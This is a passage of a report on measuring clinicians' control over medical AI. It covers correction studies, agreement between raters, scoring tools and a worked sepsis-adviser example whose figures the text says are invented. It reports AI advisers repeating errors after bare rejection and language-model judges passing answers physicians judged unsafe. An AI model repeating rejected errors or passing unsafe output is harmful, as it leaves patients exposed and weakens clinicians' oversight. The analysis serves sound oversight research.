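If a hospital's sub-requirement says only that the doctor can reject the AI's recommendation, a working reject button satisfies it. But ClinTraj suggests that if the button signals only that the doctor disagreed, the system's next recommendation will usually contain the same error. The doctor then has to catch it again, possibly on a busier day, or a colleague on the next shift has to catch it without knowing about the first rejection.

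The button still has value because a doctor who rejects a recommendation can order the right treatment herself, which protects the patient whatever the software does next. The button may be all the oversight needed for a drug interaction warning that appears once. Chen and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a veto without content "is not oversight of a trajectory", because they measured the AI's later proposals and not the care that a doctor would have given. But their result does show that the button alone is not enough for a system that keeps advising on the same patient.

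For such systems, a hospital could add two sub-requirements. The doctor's reason for rejecting a recommendation has to reach the system, and someone has to check the recommendations that follow, especially once new results arrive. An assessor could judge the second sub-requirement by the share of rejections followed by defensible advice at the next two updates. If the software cannot use the doctor's reason, the hospital could let doctors switch off its advice for the patient concerned.

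Asking doctors for reasons makes rejecting advice slower than accepting it, which conflicts with the requirement in medical ethics that departing from a recommendation should be as easy as following it. The prose result suggests that doctors would not need to fill in a structured form, which would reduce this conflict a little. But the prose contained everything in the structured version, and nobody tested a short note such as "allergic to penicillin". Short notes would be worth testing because they are what a busy doctor is most likely to write.

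### Replayed patients and machine-written corrections

No clinician oversaw the AI in this study. A language model wrote the corrections, using the results available at the time of the error. Annotators rated 72% of the corrections clinically valid and thought that 9% introduced a new risk. An experienced doctor might write better corrections and could correct the system again the next day, whereas the audit allowed only one correction. The 30.2% is therefore the rate at which new unsafe proposals appeared, and a doctor might have stopped some of them.

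The replay also limited what the AI could achieve. It had no results for tests that the real clinicians never ordered, so even a good request for one could not improve the AI's later decisions. The American sample included only patients who survived without intensive care, so it shows little about how corrections work in the sickest patients.

The results also depend on which AI systems were tested. Seven systems ran on the Chinese cases, but only four, all hosted by the researchers, ran on the American and teaching cases. GPT-5.6 Sol was not among the four, partly because the rules for MIMIC-IV do not allow its records to be sent to public AI services. Stronger models might use corrections better or reconsider them more readily when new results arrive.

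The work is a preprint, and no peer-reviewed version seems to have been published yet. The large difference between bare rejection and structured correction appeared in all three sources, which makes it fairly convincing. The increase in new problems also appeared in all three, but its confidence interval runs from about 2 to 19 points, so its size is much less certain.

### Which decisions were errors?

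In their final ratings, the clinical annotators confirmed an error in only 84 of the 150 events. In the other 66, the language model had flagged a decision that the annotators did not judge to be an error, so "resolving" it could mean abandoning a good plan. Among the 84 confirmed errors, the resolution rate was still 54 points higher with structured correction than with bare rejection, so the main result does not depend on the unconfirmed cases.

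But the annotators often disagreed with each other. In a pilot, all ten rated the same 50 supposed errors from the Chinese hospital's cases. Chen and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Question | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Does the decision contain an error? | 0.28 |
| Could it cause moderate or severe harm? | 0.16 |
| Is it unacceptable? | 0.04 |

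If the annotators had called half of the decisions errors, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that any two of them agreed about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They agreed hardly more than chance would predict on whether a decision was unacceptable.

The low kappas may partly reflect how common each answer was, as in the earlier example of two assessors with 84% agreement. The same thing happened in *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, a review of patient records in which GP reviewers agreed in 92.9% of cases about whether avoidable harm had occurred, but kappa was only 0.12. If the ClinTraj annotators called only a tenth of the decisions unacceptable, a kappa of 0.04 would be compatible with 83% raw agreement. The preprint gives the pilot's kappas but not the underlying counts, so readers cannot check this explanation.

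The selection of cases probably lowered agreement as well. The language model had already flagged all 50 decisions, so the pilot contained few that were obviously fine. In the main study, annotators rated every decision in a run, good and bad. The researchers measured agreement there with Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that suits changing groups of raters and ordered scales. Alpha was 0.63 for whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, but even with the full range of decisions, it was only 0.28 for clinical validity and 0.23 for potential harm.

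### How the researchers settled disagreements

When the three annotators' ratings were close, the researchers took the middle one. They sent a decision to a senior physician if the harm ratings differed by two or more levels, if the validity ratings ran from unacceptable to acceptable, or if an annotator disputed a critical action. At least one of these conditions applied to 23% of decisions. For example, a decision with harm ratings of 0, 1 and 3 went to a senior physician, because taking the middle rating of 1 would have hidden one annotator's belief that the patient could die or suffer permanent injury.

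Senior physicians also reviewed a random tenth of the remaining decisions and moved only 2% of these into or out of "unacceptable" or "potentially unsafe". This supports the rule for referring decisions, but the senior physicians could see the annotators' ratings, which may have made them more likely to agree.

Only one senior physician settled each referred decision, so the study cannot show whether another would have decided differently. The three seniors are also co-authors who defined the rating criteria. They are well placed to apply the criteria as intended, but an outside cardiologist might not reach the same result. A hospital using this procedure should have at least some referred decisions settled twice, by people who did not write the criteria.

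Using a language model as the only assessor would be worse. The model's agreement (kappa) with the final clinical ratings was 0.54 for the final diagnosis, 0.28 for unacceptable decisions and 0.21 for potentially unsafe ones. It rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the clinical ratings. Of the decisions it rated severely harmful, 71% had a lower harm level in the clinical ratings.

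The language model and the clinical raters also differed on the oversight results. For the Chinese hospital's cases, the model found new unsafe problems after 45.1% of structured corrections, and the clinical raters after 28.0%. Both found more new problems after corrections than after bare rejections, so a language model may still be useful for comparing two designs. A hospital should not use the model's ratings to decide whether a system meets a fixed safety threshold.

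### Poor definitions or real disagreement?

Clinicians disagreed about harm long before they assessed AI. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* found that reviewers of hospital deaths had good agreement on whether an adverse event had occurred but only fair agreement on whether it was preventable. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, the reliability of a single reviewer's preventability rating was 0.14, though averaging the ratings of four reviewers improved it.

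Chen and colleagues regard harm as a contested clinical judgment. They explain that clinicians disagree about which omissions count, how long an action can wait, and where moderate harm becomes severe. If they are right, a safety rate means little unless the report also states whose standard it uses.

But clearer definitions could settle much of what they list. Their definition of moderate harm refers to a "credible potential for clinically significant harm", and two cardiologists could agree on everything that might happen to a patient and still disagree on whether it is "credible" or "significant". Omissions add to the disagreement because the worst part of a decision sets its rating. If one annotator thinks of a missing test and another does not, their ratings can be two levels apart, even though they would agree about the test if someone pointed it out.

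*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) asked more specific questions than ClinTraj and found much better agreement. Specialists and other physicians rated single listed actions, such as starting a particular antibiotic at a stated dose, on a nine-point scale from harmful to necessary. For actions judged appropriate or inappropriate, the three raters' scores fell within a three-point band 95.5% of the time. This figure is not corrected for chance agreement and excludes actions in the uncertain middle of the scale. Wu and colleagues call judgments of severe harm "inherently noisy", and they counted harm as severe only when all three raters did. The comparison with ClinTraj suggests that specific questions improve agreement, but the two studies also used different cases and raters.

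Missing information is another possible cause. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met written criteria. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguous. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% where nothing was uncertain.

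This counts against the idea that assessors disagree mainly because medicine is uncertain. However, the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so filling the gaps would probably leave most of the disagreement in place. Differences in physicians' general leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgments. Most of the variation was specific to the case, and Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell whether it came from stable differences of opinion or from physicians being inconsistent, because no physician judged the same case twice.

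Repeat ratings are therefore the most useful missing evidence. The ten ClinTraj annotators could rate the same 50 decisions again after a month, without seeing their first answers. If they often contradicted themselves, much of the disagreement between annotators would come from each one's own inconsistency, which neither better definitions nor debate would fully remove. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with borderline cell changes agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

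If the annotators were consistent, the researchers could split the harm question in two, asking first what would probably happen to the patient if a test waited until the next day, and then whether that outcome counts as moderate harm. Different answers to the first question would show a real clinical disagreement, while different labels for the same expected outcome would show that "moderate harm" needs a better definition.

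The researchers could also randomly assign annotators to use either the current definitions or a new version that adds a list of required actions, time limits and examples of each harm level. Better agreement with the new version would show that the current wording caused some of the disagreement, but not that the new time limits were right, since annotators can apply a bad rule consistently.

Until someone runs these tests, the evidence seems to favour a mixture of causes, and vague definitions probably explain much of the disagreement about harm. The cause matters for any hospital that scores its doctors on errors they missed. If such a hospital used the language model's list of 150 errors as its answer key, a doctor who accepted all 150 decisions would be marked wrong 66 times for agreeing with the clinical raters.

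A hospital can avoid this by having several clinicians judge each test case beforehand and basing its pass mark only on errors they agree about. It can report the contested cases separately. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well AI judges the urgency of a patient's condition, similarly uses physicians' agreement to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones. The hospital's score would be fairer to doctors, but it would probably overstate how well they handle ordinary work, because the clearest errors are likely to be the easiest to catch.

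## Scoring tools and agreement between assessors

The ClinTraj annotators hardly agreed beyond chance on which AI decisions were unacceptable. Two raters in Montreal agreed far more closely when using a tool that scores how responsible digital health products are. Their agreement was almost perfect on "human agency", the item closest to human command. But they rated excerpts from developers' websites, which describe what a product offers its users and show little about whether users catch its mistakes.

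### How the responsibility tool came about

Lehoux, Rocha de Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive, Valid, and Reliable Tool to Assess the Degree of Responsibility*, adapted an older tool, designed for health innovations in general, to assess software with or without AI. Their broad idea of responsibility covers health inequalities, affordability and environmental harm as well as users' control over the product.

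The team began with concept mapping. They found 40 principles in 56 existing tools, and four researchers independently matched these to the older tool to see what it lacked. They then added items on human agency, interoperability and data governance, and adapted the items on frugality and environmental impact to software.

The team then ran an online Delphi survey of experts on the new items. It invited 799 people, of whom 26 completed the first round and 14 the second. An item passed if at least 51% of the experts gave it one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale and the ratings were not too spread out. By the end, 22 of 26 survey questions had passed. In the first round, 96% of the experts considered human agency important but only 69% found its definition clear, which rose to 83% in the second round. The result shows mainly that the item makes sense to academics, because 21 of the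 26 first-round experts worked in higher education and only one in a health care facility.

In the last phase, two members of the team tested the tool's reliability on 25 products.

An assessor using the finished tool first checks five screening criteria, such as whether public evidence shows that the product is safe and effective. A product that fails them gets no valid score. The assessor then grades up to 14 attributes from A (a high degree of responsibility) to D (no particular signs of it). Human agency is one of these attributes and not a screening criterion, so a product with a D for human agency can still get a valid overall score. Its scale describes four things that a product can offer clinicians and patients:

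- help in understanding the output
- someone to discuss its implications with, such as a dedicated contact point
- freedom to act on their own goals without undue pressure, including the freedom to override the AI
- a way to have concerns acted on, such as an appeal, an audit or an ombudsman

Understanding corresponds to epistemic access and the freedom to override corresponds to causal power, two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. No item on the list covers how much time users have or how often they spot an error.

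### Agreement on 25 products

Of the 25 products, 13 used AI, including a system that screens for diabetic eye disease. Developers intended 13 of the 25 only for use outside clinical settings, so we can learn little from the sample about decision support on a ward.

The team searched each developer's website for terms of use, privacy policies, user guides and annual reports, and copied the relevant excerpts into a spreadsheet for the raters. Where a start-up had published too little, Lehoux filled the gaps with text adapted from other developers' websites so that the raters could score every item. This is reasonable in a test of agreement, but it made some of the products partly fictional. Unlike a hospital's assessors, the raters did not have to find the evidence or decide what to do when it was missing, which removed two likely causes of disagreement.

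The table gives the results for each item. The last column is a judgment about relevance and does not come from the study.

| Item | Agreement | Gwet coefficient (95% CI) | Bearing on human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the definition of a digital health product | 100% | 1.00 | None |
| Is on general release | 100% | 1.00 | None |
| Discloses key risks, all products | 100% | 1.00 | Little (data sales and security) |
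| Discloses key risks, AI products only | 85% | 0.79 (0.44–1) | Indirect (bias in the training data) |
| Human agency, after rewording | 99% | 0.96 (0.90–1) | Direct |
| Interoperability | 96% | 0.87 (0.72–1) | Indirect (extra work for users) |
| Software frugality | 94% | 0.84 (0.72–0.95) | Little (ease of use) |
| Data governance | 95% | 0.88 (0.75–1) | Little (auditable records) |
| Environmental impact of software | 100% | 0.99 (0.98–1) | None |

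The other nine attributes come from the older tool, which the team had tested before.

When the raters first scored human agency, they reached only moderate agreement (a coefficient between 0.41 and 0.60 on the team's scale). The team revised the definition and the raters scored the item again. The table shows the second result. The clearer wording probably helped, but the raters had also had practice with the item, and if they scored the same products, they may have remembered them. New raters scoring new products would show how much of the improvement came from the wording.

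Assessors agreed least on the only item specific to AI, which asks whether the developer explains how it dealt with bias in the training data. The 85% agreement presumably means they agreed on 11 of the 13 AI products, which is why the confidence interval is so wide.

The figures for the A-to-D grades also include partial credit for near misses. The coefficient is weighted this way, and the percentage must be too, because 99% of 25 products is not a whole number. If the grades are evenly spaced, two raters who are one grade apart get 89% of the credit for a perfect match. If one rater gave every product an A and the other gave every product a B, their weighted agreement would be 89% and their Gwet coefficient 0.79, which counts as "substantial" on the team's scale even though they never agreed exactly.

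Gwet's coefficient corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but it estimates chance differently and stays high when nearly everything passes. In the earlier example of two assessors who agreed on 84 of 100 deployments, kappa was 0.11. Gwet's method puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, so the same table gives:

Gwet coefficient = (0.84 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.80

Lehoux and colleagues had a good reason to choose this statistic, because kappa can be very low even when raters rarely disagree. But the 0.80 does not show how rarely both assessors failed the same deployment.

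Lehoux and colleagues acknowledge that they did not choose the raters or products at random, and that the tool's reliability depends on raters knowing it well. For formal assessments, they recommend that two to five raters score independently and then discuss their differences, without forcing a consensus or averaging the scores.

### Two scales for oversight itself

The responsibility tool treats control as one concern among many. *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical device* (Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues, 2025) presents a risk score for AI medical software that covers oversight more explicitly. CORE-MD is a European research consortium on evidence for medical devices. According to Caiani (2025), a co-author of the paper, a high score calls for extensive clinical investigation before approval. With a lower score, more evidence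 after approval may make up for less evidence before it.

CORE-MD (2024) lists three parts of the score: valid clinical association (whether the software's output is linked to the patient's condition), technical performance and clinical performance. Each part gets 1 to 3 points, and fewer points mean lower risk. In slides about the score, Rademakers (2023) made "Transparency and Oversight" a single entry, with 1 for easy, 2 for difficult and 3 for impossible.

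That entry combines two questions that can have different answers, how easy a system is to understand and how easy it is to oversee. A sepsis model built from a hundred variables may be impossible to understand, yet easy to oversee if it only gives advice and the doctor has time to examine the patient. A pump that follows a simple published dosing rule is easy to understand, but nobody can oversee it if it changes the dose every few seconds. Assessors who agree on all the facts about the sepsis model might still enter 3 because it is opaque, 1 because it is easy to oversee, or 2 as a compromise. Six of the nine possible pairs of answers are mixed and need a rule for combining them.

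Even if every assessor gave the pump a 3, a reader could not tell whether the manufacturer should explain it better or slow it down. Two separate items would solve both problems. If a single number is needed, the score could use the worse of the two grades.

Disagreement between assessors matters because a single point could affect how much testing a device gets before sale. The abstract of the 2025 paper mentions no reliability test, and the paper is a perspective, a format more suited to proposals than to validation. CORE-MD planned to refine the score as the AI Act takes effect and to build software that calculates it. The software would add the points correctly, but a person would still have to choose most of the grades.

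A five-step scale of autonomy avoids the double question. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) used it to classify human oversight in 65 randomised trials of medical AI. The study's main aim was to check the trials against CONSORT-AI, a guideline on what such trials should report.

| Level | What the AI does | Trials |
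|---|---|---|
| Data presentation | Highlights areas for a clinician to review | 27 |
| Clinical decision support | Calculates a risk score that a clinician interprets | 14 |
| Conditional automation | Acts by itself, with a clinician as backup | 6 |
| High automation | Acts by itself, with no clinician to back it up or validate it | 16 |
| Full automation | Does the same across all populations or systems | 0 |
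| Not clear from the report | | 2 |

Two researchers classified the trials independently and settled conflicts by discussion. They report no agreement statistic, so readers cannot tell how often they disagreed. For example, if a sepsis system's antibiotic order goes through unless a doctor cancels it within ten minutes, one researcher could choose conditional automation because the doctor is a backup, while the other could choose decision support because the doctors in the trial looked at every order. Publishing both researchers' original classifications next to the agreed ones would have shown how often such disagreements occurred.

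All 65 trials satisfied the guideline's item on explaining how the AI's output contributed to decisions or other parts of care, but the researchers could not determine the level of human oversight in two of them. A report can therefore satisfy this item without giving enough information to assess oversight.

The researchers also disagreed several times over two overlapping items. One covered which input data a trial accepted, and the other covered how it handled poor-quality data. Raters can therefore have trouble with items that overlap, as well as with single items that combine two questions.

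The autonomy scale is useful for describing a trial, but it does not measure the quality of oversight. It gives the same label, "clinical decision support", to a doctor who checks every risk score against the patient's chart and a doctor who accepts every score without reading it.

### What averaging does

When one assessor is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to average the scores of several. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) provides figures that show how much this helps. The study's assessors rated the quality of written answers to patients, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic of averaging but cannot predict how well assessors would agree about a hospital's oversight.

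Six senior diabetes clinicians in the UK rated 288 answers to questions about glucose readings and living with diabetes. A chatbot wrote half the answers and the clinicians wrote the rest, and no clinician rated their own. Three clinicians scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including accuracy, clarity and empathy. For the average of the six qualities, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.272 for a single clinician's rating and 0.529 for the mean of three clinicians' ratings.

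The figure for three clinicians follows from the figure for one. Call the ICC for one clinician r. The rest of the variation in scores, 1 − r, comes from the raters and from error. Averaging k raters keeps the real differences between the answers and divides the rest by k, provided that the raters' errors are independent:

reliability of k raters = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With r = 0.272 and k = 3, it gives 0.816 / 1.544 = 0.529.

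Researchers often treat 0.75 as the start of good reliability. Solving the formula for k shows how many clinicians that would take:

k = 0.75 × (1 − 0.272) / (0.272 × (1 − 0.75)) = 8.03, or about eight

Reaching an ICC of 0.90 would take about 24 clinicians. These numbers are uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the ICC of one clinician runs from 0.193 to 0.342, so reaching 0.75 could take from 6 to 13 clinicians. For clinical accuracy alone, the ICC for one clinician was 0.087, and reaching 0.75 would take about 32 clinicians.

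Few hospitals could afford eight assessors for every AI system. Writing more precise questions would probably cost less. If better definitions raised one assessor's reliability from 0.27 to 0.50, three assessors could reach 0.75.

Averaging does not remove errors that the assessors share. If all eight assessors take a signed training register as proof that doctors can spot a bad sepsis alert, their average score will be very reliable but may still be wrong.

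In the diabetes study, the single-rater ICC was 0.272 across all answers, but only 0.154 among the chatbot's answers and 0.045 among the clinicians' answers. Much of the overall agreement therefore seems to come from the difference between the two groups, since the chatbot scored about 0.8 points higher on average. The raters also identified the source correctly in 81% of ratings, so a shared opinion of chatbots may have contributed. Similarly, an oversight score might distinguish hospitals that have an oversight programme from those that don't, but be almost useless for ranking the hospitals that have one.

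### Language models as raters

Language models could supply as many raters as a hospital wants at little cost, but their scores depend heavily on how the task is set up. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four models score treatment advice for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes. The same models had written the advice, half of it using reference documents meant to improve it. Each model scored the advice out of 100 on seven questions, both from its own knowledge and with a rubric listing what good advice for that patient should contain. Three senior diabetes specialists had validated the rubrics.

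Average scores for the seven questions ranged from 74 to 78 without a rubric and from 27 to 66 with one. The score for whether the advice took account of the patient's other illnesses fell least, by about 8 points. The score for cost-effectiveness, which depended on South Korea's reimbursement rules, fell most, by about 50 points.

The narrow range of scores without a rubric is weak evidence of agreement, because the models also distinguished less between better and worse advice. Without a rubric, they scored advice written with the reference documents 10 to 17 points higher than the other advice. With a rubric, the gap was 20 to 72 points. Part of the wider gap may reflect how closely the documents matched the rubric. The scoring procedure also changed, because with a rubric the models graded each element from 0 to 2 and a formula combined the grades. Baek and colleagues have not yet compared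 the scores with clinicians' judgments, so their results show that a rubric makes the models distinguish more between pieces of advice, but not that they do so correctly.

A rubric did not make every model's scores more consistent. For one of the four models, the standard deviation between repeated runs rose from 5.7 points without a rubric to 12.6 with one.

Small changes in a rating model's instructions can greatly change its ratings. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of three commercial programs that write clinical notes. Changing only the instruction to the rating model raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. The paper also cites a study of pediatric decision support in which language models agreed with physicians when rating safety on a graded scale. When told to give a pass or fail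 instead, the same models passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians considered unsafe.

A hospital that used a language model to score its oversight would need to fix the model version, the instruction and the scoring rule in advance, and report them with the result. Using several models may not help much. In the study of decision support for children, the models agreed with one another more than with the physicians, which suggests that they share some errors. Averaging their scores could produce a very stable result without bringing it closer to the physicians' view.

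### Perfect agreement about paperwork

Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example in which a useless rater still shows high agreement with clinicians. The clinicians have labelled 100 AI-written notes, five of them unsafe. One rater passes every note. Another finds all five unsafe notes but wrongly fails five safe ones. Both agree with the clinicians on 95 notes. Gwet's coefficient is about 0.95 for the first rater and 0.94 for the second, while kappa is 0 and 0.64 respectively.

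When assessors score paperwork, they can agree even more closely but learn even less, because people agree most easily about what they can see on a page. In the diabetes study, two of the researchers compared 24 of the chatbot's answers with the reference passages the software had retrieved, and graded how well they matched. Their ICC was 0.875. The clinicians who judged whether answers were medically accurate, which takes knowledge that is not on the page, had an ICC of 0.087. The raters and samples differed, so the comparison is rough.

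Developers of scoring tools can make this worse by replacing items that cause disagreement. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that rubrics can narrow towards whatever people can label reliably. Suppose assessors keep disagreeing about the item "doctors can recognise a wrong sepsis alert". The developers change it to "the hospital trains doctors to recognise wrong sepsis alerts", and later to "the hospital keeps a register of this training". Agreement rises with each version, and assessors who check the same register will agree on the last one, but it no longer measures whether doctors can recognise a wrong alert.

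Suppose 20 hospitals all keep such a register. In tests with seeded errors, doctors at ten of them catch 80% of the wrong alerts, and doctors at the other ten catch 20%. Two assessors who check only the registers will give all 20 hospitals the same score and agree on every one. Gwet's coefficient will be 1, but kappa will be undefined because chance agreement is also 100% and the formula divides zero by zero.

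The human agency item in the responsibility tool may be better than that, since a product without an override button gives its users less control. Researchers could test this by planting errors in A-rated and D-rated products and comparing how many of them users catch. If users of the A-rated products catch no more, then the raters agreed almost perfectly on how developers describe their products.

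## A worked example for a sepsis treatment adviser

Most scoring tools examine documents, and most experiments test one skill. A hospital that wants to know whether its clinicians are in control of a particular system needs both kinds of evidence and a rule for combining them. This example works through the steps for an invented hospital with 40 doctors on its rota. Its software recommends fluids and antibiotics for patients with sepsis and updates its advice every four hours. The thresholds and results are also invented, and any figure from a real study appears with the study's name.

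### Seven sub-requirements

The requirement is that clinicians remain in command of the adviser. The table splits it into seven parts.

| Sub-requirement | Indicator | Evidence | Threshold | Assessor | Retest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned authority | Shifts with a named doctor whose login can change and cancel the adviser's orders | Four weeks of rotas, checked against software permissions | 100% of shifts | Patient safety officer | New rota or permissions |
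| Competence | Doctors, including locums, who score at least 8 out of 10 in a quiz on the adviser's limits | Quiz results, checked against the rota | 95% of doctors | Education lead | Software update; new doctors |
| Usable information | Correct answers, within a minute, about what a screen shows and what is missing | 15 doctors, ten screens each | 90% of answers | Usability specialist | New display |
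| Enough time | Shifts that leave doctors the time proper reviews take | Timed reviews; records of 40 shifts | 90% of shifts | Manager from another department | Fewer staff; 20% more recommendations |
| Detection of errors | Seeded serious errors caught; correct advice rejected | Simulation | At least 80% caught, at the lower end of the 95% interval; at most 25% of correct advice rejected | Two clinicians from another hospital | Software update; one year |
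| Effective correction or shutdown | Drills in which staff cancel an order or stop the adviser before a wrong dose reaches the patient | Ten timed drills, half of them at night | 10 of 10 | Patient safety officer and pharmacist | Change to the adviser or pharmacy system |
| Safe work without the system | Simulated patients treated safely with the adviser switched off | 16 doctors, six patients each | 85% of patients | Two clinicians from another hospital | One year |

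Several rows resemble the requirements in the University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements*, which uses an autonomous infusion pump in intensive care as its example. Under those requirements, clinicians should keep the core skills to take over when the pump fails, be able to override it manually, and receive alerts that tell them what it is doing without overloading them. The guidance suggests checking such requirements through simulation or interviews. Interviews would help assess the display, but they are weak evidence of skill because doctors can misjudge their own abilities.

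The first four rows describe what doctors need to catch errors, and the fifth shows whether they catch them. If detection fails, a low score for time or information may explain why. If those scores are good, the doctors may trust the adviser too much.

Like small usability tests, the drills are better at finding faults than at showing that faults are rare. Ten successes in ten drills are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%. Since the adviser keeps advising on the same patient, each correction drill should continue through the next two updates to see whether the rejected advice comes back.

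### Which errors to plant

The planted errors have to be dangerous, and clinicians have to agree that they are errors. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazards for an AI system that doses fluids and vasopressors, and three of them involve fluids:

- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid (at most 20 ml an hour) to a patient with low blood pressure
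- giving no fluid to a patient whose blood pressure and central venous pressure are both low, which suggests that too little fluid is circulating
- giving more than 240 ml an hour to a patient with normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and more than ten litres of accumulated fluid

The hospital could adapt these and add antibiotic errors, such as penicillin for a patient with a known allergy.

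However, a numerical limit alone does not make an error clear. In the intensive care records used in the 2022 study, clinicians had done the first of these things in 53.7% of the instances where blood pressure was low. Festor and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The hospital's test case therefore has to rule out that explanation, for example by giving the patient confusion and a high lactate level.

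Complex patients are even harder to use as test cases, because marking a doctor wrong on one would reveal little about her. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians written cases for which five experts had rated every possible treatment. As many as four treatments shared the top rating. Without AI advice, the physicians chose a top-rated treatment only 47.1% of the time, and they picked an average of 7.7 different treatments per case.

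But the adviser may be least reliable for these patients. When the same researchers checked their AI system against the records of 6,928 patients, its advice looked better overall than the clinicians' decisions. The advantage disappeared in patients with many abnormal results and in those for whom very different treatments were plausible. The hospital could therefore include some complex cases and report their results separately, as with other contested cases.

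The hospital also needs a rule for what counts as catching an error. In the 2026 experiment, physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose a top-rated one 56.3% of the time. Always following the recommendation would have given them a top-rated treatment only 31.8% of the time. Many had kept part of a poor recommendation and changed the rest. The hospital therefore counts an error as caught if the final orders no longer contain the hazard, whether or not the physician pressed "reject".

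The way requests for help are counted can decide the result. In the simulated ward of Festor and colleagues, physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%). Counting requests for a senior opinion as catches raises the share to 92% (86% to 98%). If the lower end of the interval had to reach 80%, the same physicians would pass only when those requests were counted. The imaginary hospital counts a request for help as a catch only if a senior doctor is on duty to answer at that hour.

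A physician who decides to stop an unsafe recommendation may also be persuaded to reverse that decision. In the same study, the nurse tried to persuade each physician to accept the recommendation in one of the two unsafe cases. Two junior physicians who had decided to stop it then let it through. The hospital could add a similar challenge to a few of its cases and report the result separately.

### How many errors are enough?

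Ten doctors each review 21 recommendations, seven of them seriously wrong. Together they catch 63 of the 70 errors, or 90%. The hospital calculates the lower end of the 95% interval with the Wilson formula, which *Geostatistical analysis and mapping of malaria risk in children of Mozambique* recommends over the simpler textbook interval:

lower limit = [p + z²/(2n) − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

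Here p is the share caught, n is the number of errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 70, the lower limit is 81%, just above the threshold.

That pass is premature, because one doctor's results are not independent of each other. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview people in clusters, and they correct for it with the design effect, explained in *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys*:

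design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

In the hospital's test, m is the number of errors per doctor. The intra-clinician correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike one doctor's results are than the results of different doctors. With m = 7 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.6. The 70 results are then equivalent to 70 / 1.6 ≈ 44 independent ones, and the lower limit drops to 78%, below the threshold. To regain the original precision, the hospital needs 70 × 1.6 = 112 observations, or 16 doctors with seven errors each.

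The correlation may be higher than 0.1. When Sivaraman and colleagues planned the size of their sepsis experiment, they allowed for values from 0.1 to 0.4. At 0.4, the design effect is 3.4, and the hospital would need 238 observations from 34 of its 40 doctors. It could start with 16 doctors, estimate the correlation from their results, and test more doctors if necessary.

Showing each doctor fewer errors lowers the design effect but requires more doctors. With four errors each and a correlation of 0.1, 91 observations from 23 doctors are enough. The hospital must decide whether it is easier to release 16 doctors for a long session or 23 for a shorter one.

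The choice of errors adds uncertainty that this calculation does not include. If all 16 doctors see the same seven errors, one very easy error raises everyone's score. The hospital therefore prepares 14 errors and gives each doctor seven of them. More errors would be better, but each one takes time to write and check.

### Does the rota leave enough time?

To score the time available, the hospital compares the minutes a proper review takes with the minutes the rota leaves for it. Published figures for review time differ widely. Physicians in the 2026 experiment took a median of 106 seconds to decide each written case, while Festor and colleagues allowed about seven minutes per patient in the simulated ward.

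The hospital times its own doctors in the simulation and finds that 90% of correct reviews take four minutes or less. It uses four minutes in its calculation because the median would be too short for half of the reviews. It then looks at how the night doctor spends a 12-hour shift.

| Minutes per shift | Typical night | Busy night |
|---|---|---|
| Length of shift | 720 | 720 |
| Admissions, ward calls, handovers and breaks | 630 | 660 |
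| Left for reviews | 90 | 60 |
| Needed for reviews, at four minutes each | 72 (18 recommendations) | 96 (24 recommendations) |
| Difference | 18 to spare | 36 short |

On the busy night, the doctor has two and a half minutes per recommendation and will have to skip some reviews or rush them all. The assessor finds enough time on 37 of the 40 sampled shifts, or 92.5%, so the hospital passes. For shifts like the three that failed, the hospital could still add a doctor or hold back the adviser's less urgent recommendations.

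The assessor should also check the busiest hour, because a shift total can hide short periods of overload. Even on a quiet night, four recommendations that arrive within ten minutes need 16 minutes of review. Managers can also undo the benefit of a generous rota by setting productivity targets. Gaube and colleagues warn about targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

### Three ways to combine the results

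Suppose the full detection test goes badly, and the 16 doctors catch only 67 of the 112 errors, or 60%. Every other sub-requirement passes.

| Sub-requirement | Score | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned authority | 100 | 100 | Pass |
| Competence | 95 | 95 | Pass |
| Usable information | 93 | 90 | Pass |
| Enough time | 93 | 90 | Pass |
| Detection of errors | 60 | 80 (lower limit) | Fail |
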